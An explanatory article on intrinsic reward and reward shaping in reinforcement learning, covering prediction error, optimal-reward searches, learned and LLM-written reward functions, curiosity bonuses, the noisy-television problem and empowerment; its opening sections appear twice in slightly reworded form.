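# Intrinsic reward and reward shaping: can agents generate their own reinforcement?

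## What is a reward, and what makes one intrinsic?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually a human designer sets the reward, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for every second a robot takes to cross a room. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own condition, for instance from how badly it predicted what it has just seen, or from whether it has reached a goal it chose itself. In reward shaping, a related technique, a designer adds extra reward to a task to speed up learning of that task. Engineers use either technique when a task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from. Intrinsic reward also raises the question of whether a learner can supply its own reinforcement, which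 psychologists were asking about monkeys and children long before it came up for software.

The word "reinforcement" comes from the study of animal learning. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms to psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", according to which the tendency to produce an action grows stronger if the action leads to a satisfactory state of affairs or an improvement.

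### The learning loop

In the standard account, at each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a component called the critic issues a reward. The critic only scores the agent, whereas what machine learning calls a teacher would also tell it what it should have done. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing that policy.

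A reward of zero means no reward, and in many tasks nearly every reward is zero. A chess program may make forty moves for nothing before it gets a single point for the win. It would be no use for such an agent to chase the next reward alone, so it aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*).

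The agent only finds out the true return afterwards. Many agents therefore learn a value function, written V(s), which estimates the return that will follow from state s. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, and the difference is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent's old estimate of the value of state s is V(s). A better estimate is the reward r it just received plus the discounted value of the new state s′. The error δ is the better estimate minus the old one. When δ is positive, things went better than expected, so the agent raises V(s) and makes the action it took more likely. When δ is negative, it does the reverse.

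An agent walks down a corridor with two squares, A and then B, to a dish of food worth 10. γ is 0.9, both values start at zero, and the agent corrects each estimate by half the error δ. On the first run, the error is zero until the agent reaches the food, where δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and V(B) rises to 5. (The value after the food is zero because nothing follows it.) On the second run, the step from A to B still gives no reward, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The agent now learns to step towards B because B has come to predict food. After many runs, V(B) settles at 10 and V(A) at 9, and the errors vanish because the agent fully predicts the food. If someone then empties the dish, δ at the end of the corridor is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

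Neuroscientists are interested in this quantity because, as Barto notes, some of the basic algorithms behave much like the brain's dopamine-producing neurons. Work on curiosity mostly uses "prediction error" to mean error in predicting what the agent will observe next, whereas δ measures error in predicting reward, and an agent can make either error without the other.

### Why the value function is not the answer

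On the second run down the corridor, the agent seemed to generate its own reinforcement. It received no reward at square B but still learned, using a number it had stored itself. Psychologists call this secondary reward: a stimulus that has reliably preceded a primary reward, such as food, takes on some of that reward's power. Clark Hull's drive theory, very influential in the mid-twentieth century, suggested that intrinsic reward might simply be secondary reward. Hull held that all behaviour served bodily needs like hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association with them.

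Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), set out why most psychologists abandoned Hull's explanation for curiosity. Under some conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space in preference to eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward (Harlow, 1950). Children explore very soon after birth, which leaves little time for them to have learned that exploring leads to milk. The strongest evidence is the persistence of such behaviour, which I think is the one finding Hull's theory cannot explain.

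## What is a reward, and what makes one intrinsic?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Usually a human designer decides what earns the reward, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for every second a robot takes to cross a room. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own condition, for instance from how badly it predicted what it has just seen or whether it has reached a goal it chose itself. Reward shaping is a related technique in which a designer adds extra reward to a task to speed up the learning of that same task. Engineers use both techniques when a task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from. Intrinsic reward also raises the question of whether a learner can supply its own reinforcement, which psychologists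 were asking about monkeys and children long before it came up for software.

The word "reinforcement" comes from the study of animal learning. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms to psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", the principle that the tendency to produce an action grows stronger if the action leads to a satisfactory state of affairs or an improvement.

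### The learning loop

In the standard account, at each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a component called the critic issues a reward. The critic only provides a score, whereas a teacher, in machine learning terms, would also tell the agent what it should have done. The agent learns by changing its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

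A reward of zero means no reward, and in many tasks nearly every reward is zero. A chess program may make forty moves for nothing before it gets a single point for the win. Chasing the next reward alone would get such an agent nowhere, so it aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 now. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*).

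The true return only becomes known afterwards. Many agents therefore learn a value function, written V(s), which estimates the return that will follow from state s. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, and the difference is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent starts with an estimate, V(s), of the value of state s. After it acts, it can form a better estimate by adding the reward r it just received to the discounted value of the new state s′. The error δ is the better estimate minus the old one. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, so the agent raises V(s) and makes the action it took more likely. If δ is negative, it lowers V(s) and makes the action less likely.

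Suppose a corridor has two squares, A and then B, with a dish of food worth 10 at the end. Let γ be 0.9, let both values start at zero, and let the agent correct each estimate by half the error. On the first run the error is zero until the agent reaches the food, where δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and V(B) rises to 5. (The run ends at the food, so the value after it is zero.) On the second run the step from A to B still gives no reward, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The agent now learns to step towards B because B has come to predict food. After many runs V(B) settles at 10 and V(A) at 9, and the errors fall to zero because the agent now expects the food, even though it is still worth 10. If someone then empties the dish, δ at the end of the corridor is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

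Neuroscientists are interested in δ because, as Barto notes, some of the basic algorithms behave much like the brain's dopamine-producing neurons. The literature uses "prediction error" in two senses. δ measures an error in predicting reward, while work on curiosity mostly uses the phrase for errors in predicting observations (what the agent will see next). An agent can make either error without making the other.

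### Learned reward is not intrinsic reward

On the second run down the corridor, the agent seems to make its own reinforcement. It received no reward at square B, but it still learned from a number it had produced itself. Psychologists call this secondary reward: a stimulus that has reliably preceded a primary reward, such as food, becomes somewhat rewarding itself. The psychologist Clark Hull's influential drive theory held that all behaviour served bodily needs like hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association with them. That would make intrinsic reward a form of secondary reward.

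Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain why most psychologists gave up on this explanation of curiosity. Hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach new places. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that it leads to food. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that the chance to explore stays rewarding on its own, whereas a secondary reward loses its force unless the primary reward continues to follow it.

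If the dish in the corridor stays empty for long enough, V(B) falls back to zero, followed by V(A), as Hull's theory predicts. A value function passes reward back to the earlier events that predicted it, but the reward must first come from somewhere else. Singh and his co-authors therefore class curiosity with food, as a primary reward that evolution built in from the start of life, and they warn against confusing the value function with an intrinsic reward function.

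### The critic inside the animal

If curiosity and food are both primary rewards, one might still hope to distinguish them by whether they come from inside or outside the agent. The usual diagram of the learning loop encourages this because it draws the agent and environment as separate boxes and puts the critic in the environment, so all reward seems to come from the outside world.

Singh and colleagues redrew the diagram by dividing the environment into two parts. The external environment is the world outside the animal. The internal environment is everything inside the animal except the learner, the component that learns from reward, so it includes the muscles, the state of the body and the critic. The critic turns sensations from the external environment into reward signals for the learner. The learner sends back decisions, such as the decision to move in a certain way, and the muscles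 turn these into actions. The theory's "agent" is therefore only part of the animal, and all of its reward comes from another part of the same animal.

Barto and Şimşek had described reward in much the same way in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, including what seems the hardest case, a pat on the head or a word of praise. On their account, the pat is an external stimulus like any other, and the animal's internal machinery has to convert it before it can reinforce anything. With food, the critic takes in both the food and the state of the stomach, so the same meal can be very rewarding when the animal is hungry and barely rewarding when it is full. Barto describes an experiment that shows how directly the animal's inner state affects its behaviour. Rats that had learned while hungry to run along an alley for food ran more slowly as soon as they were tested well fed,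 before they had any chance to find out that the food now pleased them less.

Barto and Şimşek conclude that, on this model, all reward is intrinsic. Agents could then generate their own reinforcement, since every animal does so all the time, but "intrinsic" would no longer distinguish one kind of reward from another. The difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward can't be whether it comes from inside or outside the body, because both kinds draw on information from both places. Harlow's monkeys needed real puzzles, just as a hungry animal needs real food.

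Psychologists call people intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake, out of interest or enjoyment, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for some separate outcome. Engineers use "intrinsic" to describe how a reward function works. They call a reward intrinsic if it is computed from the agent's own state, such as its knowledge, predictions, skills or goals, whether or not anything in the machine resembles enjoyment.

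In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan write that "intrinsic is not a synonym of internal". They give the example of a child doing homework. If the child works to escape punishment, the motive is extrinsic and external. If the child works because good marks may one day lead to a dream job, the motive is internal, since no one else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is only a means to the job. Only the child who enjoys the mathematics has an intrinsic motive.

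They propose that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information with one another (what the agent expected with what it perceived, or the new with the familiar), regardless of what the information is about. This definition doesn't refer to enjoyment or to whether the activity is a means to something else. A drive to seek surprises of any sort would qualify, but a drive to find food or water would not, because it depends on a particular sensor reading, such as one that signals hunger.

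Food turns out to be a good test of the competing definitions, and they do not agree on it:

- Barto and Şimşek reserve "extrinsic" for reward that is specific to one problem, such as playing backgammon, and call reward intrinsic when its designer meant it to help with a wide class of problems. Food could go either way on that test.
- Singh and colleagues make it a matter of degree. Eating bears closely on survival and reproduction and play bears on them distantly, so eating sits nearer the extrinsic end. Strictly, though, even sex only predicts reproductive success, and there is no sharp line anywhere on the scale.
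- *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent research agenda, counts reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes in its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. Hunger would seem to pass.
- *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that must keep several bodily needs in balance. It treats their internally computed reward as a relative of intrinsic motivation, and suggests adding curiosity on top to help them explore.

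Some of this disagreement is only about the use of a word. But the definitions differ because each is based on a different feature of the reward, and several of those features matter in their own right.

### Four questions about a reward of one's own

"The agent generates its own reinforcement" can mean at least three things: that the computation happens inside the agent, that the agent itself settled what should count as good, or that the agent learns without anyone or anything outside it evaluating the outcome. One of these can easily be true without the others. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes extrinsic reward as coming from external sources and relating directly to the desired task, which combines the first two meanings. Combining them causes few problems in ordinary engineering, where the two usually go together and a designer adds intrinsic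 and extrinsic reward in a weighted sum, but it causes more when the question is how independent the agent is.

Barto and Şimşek describe an agent in a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a few other toys. The agent receives intrinsic reward when a change in light or sound surprises it. The reward fades as it learns to predict the change, so it gets "bored" and moves on. The reward arises inside the agent, and nobody scores its play, but the designers decided that it should notice lights and sounds and be rewarded for surprise. Barto and Şimşek ask whether a learning system can meaningfully define its own internal rewards, and answer yes. For the playroom agent, that answer holds for where the reward arises, but not for the standard behind it, which the designers set.

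The standard can also be set in layers. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness, and experience teaches one of them to love a certain bakery. She may then decide to give up cake until the spring and feel pleased with herself each evening. The last standard is hers in a way that the first is not, though it would not motivate her without some older capacity for feeling pleased. For software, the bottom layer is always code or training that the agent did not choose. The usual theory requires this. By convention, whatever the agent can change at will is part of the agent, and the critic must be outside it, since an agent that could give itself any reward it liked would have no problem left to solve.

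External feedback has to be defined narrowly, because otherwise every activity would include it. A child who tries to throw a ball into a bucket can see where the ball lands, but that is only an observation. The miss is a failure only because the child was aiming at the bucket. If a parent says "bad luck, closer this time", that is external feedback, because someone else has judged the throw.

A fourth question, which the other three leave open, is whether the rewarded event happened at all. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition explicitly covers activities "physical or imaginary". The formula for δ also applies to both, since it needs only a reward and two values. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent has reached s′ or only imagined it using a world model, a learned simulator of what follows from each action.

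| Case | Where the reward arises | Who set the standard | External feedback? | Did the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a video game | In the game program, outside the agent | The game's designer | Yes, the score is itself a verdict | Yes |
| Curiosity bonus for a surprising observation | Inside the agent | The designer of the bonus; in animals, evolution | No, the world supplies observations but no verdict | Yes |
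| Reaching a self-set goal | Inside the agent, which compares result with goal | The agent picks the goal; a designer or evolution supplied the means of picking | None, unless someone else judges the result | Yes |
| Pleasant daydream | Inside the person | Evolved tastes and learned values | No | No |

Even the first row depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. A program that reads the score off the screen and converts it into a number for its own learning algorithm has a critic inside it, just as an animal does. Moving the boundary changes neither the designer's standard nor the outside verdict.

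The self-set goal and the daydream differ mainly in whether the person can fail, and less in who set the standard. Someone who resolves to run ten kilometres and stops at six can't truthfully credit herself with ten, because her legs limit how far she gets and her watch shows the distance. In a daydream, she finishes every time. The daydream might still teach her something, such as to start more slowly, if it gives her an accurate idea of how the run would go. If she merely enjoys imagining the finish, it won't necessarily reinforce running.

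## Why give an agent a reward that differs from its designer's goal?

If a designer wants a robot to collect litter, the obvious reward is one point for each piece it picks up. Animals' rewards are less direct. Natural selection favours the animals that leave the most descendants, but animals find food, warmth and play rewarding, and pursuing these leads them to leave descendants. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked when an artificial agent would also do better with a reward that differs from the goal its designer judges it by.

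### Searching for the best reward

Their framework separates two numbers that designers usually treat as one. Fitness is the designer's score for the agent's whole life. Reward is what the agent learns from at each step. To compare two reward functions, the designer gives each one to a fresh copy of the same learner, lets the copies live out their lives in a range of environments, and adds up the fitness. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner earns the most fitness on average:

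r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of what a learner using r observes and does in its life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over environments and chance events, and "arg max" means the r that makes this average largest. The formula doesn't include how much reward the agent collects. An agent might collect a lot of reward and still have low fitness, in which case the search rejects its reward function.

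The candidate rewards always include the designer's goal, expressed as one point each time fitness goes up by one. The winning reward therefore can't do worse than that one. Whether it does better depends on the agent and the environment.

In one of their experiments, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a six-by-six grid for a life of 75,000 steps. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners change from one life to the next. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for only one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

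The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. That gives four situations, and the researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning them values between −1 and 1. The winner was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. Its two values differ by 0.04, which acts as a penalty for thirst, even though thirst isn't part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. With larger penalties, some agents drank so much that they ate too little.

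With enough time, the agent wouldn't need the penalty. Drinking makes eating possible, so a value function would eventually pass some of the food's value back to the water, as it did along the corridor in the previous section. But fitness is measured over the agent's whole life, including the early part when it knows nothing. Because water is useful in every life, the penalty can spare each new agent from discovering this for itself. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that changes.

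In another experiment, the team searched 54,000 reward functions for an agent that finds its food in boxes. The food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after it opens the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which an observer would probably call play. When food appeared, the agent began eating at close to its full rate, whereas an agent rewarded only for food still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

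The researchers designed these worlds so that such behaviour would be useful. In their later paper, Singh and colleagues explain that they chose how quickly the boxes close so that running between two boxes would work better than waiting at one. The experiments show that a reward that differs from the goal can work better than one that matches it, but not how often this would happen in environments that weren't designed to favour it.

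### Making up for an agent's limits

The designer's goal can be a poor reward for an agent with a short life. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that the same is true for agents that can't plan far ahead or can't represent their world accurately.

One of their agents lives on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see the worm until it is standing on it. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but it assumes that its current observation includes everything there is to know, so its plans ignore which corridors it has just checked.

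The researchers searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the agent hasn't done recently. The best they found was:

r = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took 50 steps ago earns about 0.97, while eating a worm earns only 0.147. Most of the agent's reward therefore comes from avoiding actions it has recently taken in the same situation, even though the designer cares only about worms.

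| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| No such limits, keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The agent that shared its designer's goal ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than an agent moving at random. Once it had found a worm somewhere, its model kept predicting worms there, and the agent got stuck. The better reward kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor. This raised its score to about two-thirds of the unlimited agent's, even though the reward did not correct the model.

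Sorg and colleagues tested what happens as a limit is lifted by letting the agent see the worm and varying how many moves ahead it could plan. With no planning, the agent acts at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two more moves ahead. At a depth of eight, the agent can plan all the way to the worm from anywhere on the grid, and the advantage disappears. They conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits would do best with its designer's goal as its reward. If so, the case for a different reward weakens as agents get more capable, though it would vanish only for an agent that could handle everything its environment might contain.

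The best reward depends on which limit the agent has. In another of their grids, the agent can't tell apart two squares in a dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it keeps going in and out of the same side of the room, predicting that it will come out on the other side, and eats 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward includes a penalty for being where the agent's predictions tend to fail, which is the opposite of a curiosity bonus for surprise. With this reward, the agent walks round the room and eats 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps.

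### Learning the reward

A search that tries every candidate only works if the reward function has a few adjustable numbers. A neural network has thousands or more. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore let the reward function improve gradually while the agent learned. Their agent contains two networks, a policy with adjustable numbers θ (theta) and an intrinsic reward function with adjustable numbers η (eta). Training repeats four steps:

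1. The agent acts for a while, and the program records what it observed, what it did and what the task paid.
2. The reward network assigns an intrinsic reward to each action.
3. In the inner loop, the agent changes its policy to get more reward, counting the task's reward and the intrinsic reward together: θ′ = θ + α∇J(task + intrinsic).
4. In the outer loop, the program changes the reward network so that the new policy will do better at the task: η′ = η + β∇J(task).

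J is the expected return, and ∇J is its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters raise J fastest. The constants α and β set how big each change is.

The outer loop is harder to compute, because the intrinsic reward affects the task's score only through the policy. The program has to multiply two effects:

(effect of η on the score) = (effect of θ′ on the score) × (effect of η on θ′)

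Suppose the network happens to give a small reward for jumping. The inner loop makes the agent jump more. The outer loop then increases the reward for jumping if the extra jumping raises the score, or reduces that reward if the score falls.

The agent with a learned reward outscored the same agent without one on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them. However, the comparison favors the learned reward, because the researchers tried several settings of their method and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its standard settings. They did less tuning on five simulated bodies learning to move, where the task gave a reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four of these and hurt it on one.

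In another version, the policy learned only from the intrinsic reward and never from the task's reward. It did about as well as the mixture on three of the five bodies, worse on one and better on one. So a learner can acquire a complicated skill, such as running, entirely from reward that a network inside it generates, as long as that network is still trained on the task's score.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, by Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), moved closer to the evolutionary picture by training one reward function over many lifetimes. Each life begins with a random policy, and only the reward function carries over, much as an animal inherits tastes but not memories. Within a life, the policy learns from intrinsic reward alone. The reward function is trained to increase the task reward collected over the whole life.

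In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life of 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal and then to go straight back on later attempts, although nobody had programmed the reward to favor new places. Two hand-designed exploration bonuses also encouraged the agent to explore, but they kept distracting it after it had found the goal.

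The learned reward also worked for agents it had never been used to train: those with reversed controls, those that could also move diagonally, and those that used a different learning algorithm. Methods that transferred a ready-made policy performed poorly with reversed controls, although one of them did better than the learned reward when nothing had changed. The proposed explanation is that a reward captures what to do, which stays the same when the controls change, while a policy captures how to do it.

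In more recent systems, a language model takes over the outer loop and writes the reward function as code. In *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes. It writes a reward function, and the system trains a new policy on it. The model then uses the task score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training to write the next version. The system keeps all the attempts in a branching tree and concentrates on the branches that look promising. *RF-Agent* reports better results than earlier methods of this kind across 17 simulated tasks, such as walking and handling objects.

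Early attempts at a hard task often score close to zero, so it is difficult to tell which are worth pursuing. Gao and colleagues therefore also ask the model to estimate how likely each reward function is to produce an expert. During the search, the system gradually shifts weight from this estimate to the scores.

Such searches can easily fail. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites both the reward and what the agent observes. In five runs on easy and medium grid-world tasks, the resulting agents succeeded at least 87% of the time. On the hard task, two runs reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

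### Where the outside feedback goes

The inner learner in these experiments doesn't need external feedback from moment to moment. The agent on the food-and-water grid, for example, learns from its own hunger and thirst. But someone had to count the meals of thousands of agents to find out that a thirst penalty of 0.04 was better than one of 0.4. Without that count, there would be no basis for choosing one reward over another.

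Systems differ in how often the outer loop needs feedback. The 2018 system uses the task's score at every update. A language model that writes reward functions needs a score for each policy it trains. *R²E* (2026), another system of this kind, generates 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, 80 in all. With the food-and-water grid, the search ends before the winning reward is put to use, so an agent with that reward can then run for its whole lifetime without being scored. The 2019 system is a less clear case. Its policy learns only from intrinsic reward, but the network that produces this reward takes the agent's full history as input, including the task rewards it has received. Without a record of the agent being rewarded at the goal, the intrinsic reward could not switch from encouraging exploration to encouraging the agent to return.

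For animals, evolution is the outer loop. Its feedback is the number of descendants an animal leaves, which the animal doesn't learn from during its life. Singh and colleagues argue that evolution made exploring and playing rewarding in themselves because animals that enjoyed them picked up skills that later helped them survive and reproduce. Their simulations support the logic of this argument but can't show that it happened this way in any particular species.

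An inherited reward also becomes less useful as the environment diverges from the one it evolved in. A taste for sweetness served people well when ripe fruit was their main sweet food, but it serves them less well now that cake is easy to get. Learning within one life doesn't fix this by itself, because a learner rewarded by sweetness gets better at finding cake.

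## What internal signals can serve as rewards, and what do agents learn from them alone?

The searches in the previous section found good rewards by scoring thousands of agents on a task. Most intrinsic rewards come from a simpler process, in which a researcher writes a formula for something that ought to be useful in almost any environment, such as novelty or control, and the agent computes it as it acts. Researchers usually add this number to the task's own reward, but in some experiments they have removed the task's reward to see what the agent would learn without it.

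### Going where it has seldom been

The simplest signal is how rarely the agent has been somewhere. The program keeps a count, N(s), of its visits to each state s, and a common formula for the bonus is:

r = 1/√N(s)

The first visit to a place gives a reward of 1, the fourth gives 0.5 and the hundredth gives 0.1, so the agent gets the most reward by going to unfamiliar places. Counting works well on a small grid but badly when the agent sees through a camera, because two images are hardly ever identical and nearly every count stays at one. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar.

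Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheap substitute for counting. One neural network, whose random weights never change, turns each observation into a list of numbers, g(s). A second network learns to reproduce that list, and its attempt is ĝ(s). The bonus is the squared distance between the two:

r = ‖g(s) − ĝ(s)‖²

The numbers in g(s) are arbitrary, but the second network learns to reproduce them accurately only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent is somewhere new. With this error added to the game's score as a bonus, the agent beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for how much a player must do before scoring at all. Burda and colleagues believed their agent was the first to do so without watching human play or reading the game's internal state. Because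 the agent also learned from the score, the result is evidence that a novelty bonus helps with a task, but it doesn't show whether the bonus alone would have been enough.

Any reward for novelty also shrinks as the agent gets to know its surroundings, until, as Yuan points out, it is too small to keep the agent exploring.

### Being wrong about what comes next

Curiosity methods usually reward surprise. The agent learns a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and its reward increases with the prediction error.

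Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, 2017) explain why the agent shouldn't try to predict every pixel. If it is looking at leaves in a breeze, it will never predict where each leaf goes, so it will stay curious about them forever. They wanted a reward that took account of things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but ignored the leaves.

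Their solution was to train another network to look at two successive observations and work out which action the agent took in between. This network needs to pick up on whatever the action changed, and it has no use for the leaves. The features it extracts from an observation are written φ(s). The forward model predicts the next set of features, φ̂(s′), and the reward is its error, multiplied by a constant η that sets the scale:

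r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze built from the video game Doom, where the only task reward was for finding a vest about 270 steps away. An ordinary agent never found it, but one with an added curiosity reward learned to find it every time. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the curious agent still succeeded, while a version that predicted pixels struggled. Agents given random numbers in place of the curiosity reward never reached the vest, so not just any extra reward was enough.

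### The noisy television

The method is less robust when the agent can trigger the randomness itself, which it could not do with the white noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by turning a well-known thought experiment into a real test. They put a television on the wall of a nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Agents rewarded for curiosity and for reaching the goal then took far longer to learn the route, though some eventually did. The action-related features that had coped with white noise didn't prevent this, presumably because the agent's own action changes the picture, so features trained to predict that action also capture what is on the screen.

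As an example of the trap, suppose the screen shows a fresh coin flip at every step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent forecasts a number between 0 and 1, and its reward is the squared error. The best forecast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so the squared error is always 0.25 and learning can't reduce it. A new room, by contrast, might give a reward of 0.6 on the first visit and half as much on each visit after that. Its total reward can never exceed 1.2, however often the agent goes back, while the screen's total passes 1.2 on the fifth flip.

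A better world model wouldn't stop an agent from being drawn to random events. Burda and colleagues note that if the reward is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, then even an agent with a perfect model of a random event earns the event's entropy on average. That is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 2.6 bits for a fair die, so an agent that found both would prefer the die.

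### Getting better at prediction

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that an agent should be curious only about what it can learn to predict, and Oudeyer and Kaplan later used the same idea to drive robots. The reward is the improvement in the agent's predictions, which researchers call learning progress:

r = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose the agent starts out convinced that the coin favours heads and forecasts 0.9. Half the time its squared error is 0.01 and half the time it is 0.81, which averages 0.41. As it watches, the forecast moves to 0.6 and then to 0.5:

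| Forecast | Average squared error (what a reward for error pays per flip) | Fall since the previous row (what a reward for progress pays) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, any time later | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for progress gets 0.16 from the screen altogether and then has no reason to stay.

Progress is hard to measure in practice, because the figures in the table are averages. With a forecast of 0.6, the error on a single flip is either 0.16 or 0.36, and a program that sees it jump from one to the other can't tell luck from learning. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. A later method, γ-Progress, gets round the difficulty by keeping a second world model that lags behind the first. The reward is high when the up-to-date model gave what happened a higher probability than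 the lagging one did:

r = log p_new(s′) − log p_old(s′)

Another method, called disagreement, trains several world models from different random starting points and rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions. Three models that forecast 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the coin have a variance of 0.06. After training on enough flips, they all forecast 0.5 and the variance is zero, although each forecast is still wrong by 0.5 every time. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's write-up of a talk Keller gave in April 2026, describes disagreement as an estimate of information gain (how much an observation changes what the agent believes) that takes little computation.

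These rewards get the agent away from the coin, but it can earn them for useless knowledge as well as useful knowledge. For example, an agent rewarded for learning progress could earn a lot of reward by memorizing a telephone directory. Learnable material also runs out eventually, as novelty does.

### Having options

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a reward based on control instead of knowledge. They called it empowerment. It measures how much influence the agent's choice of action has over what it will observe afterwards:

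E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the state that follows, or how many bits you learn about one from knowing the other. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S′) that any way of choosing actions, p(a), could produce. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. In the middle of an open floor, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, that is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. It is 1 bit at the end of a corridor, where the agent can only stay or back out, and zero in a locked cupboard. Random events that the agent can't influence, such as coin flips, don't add to empowerment.

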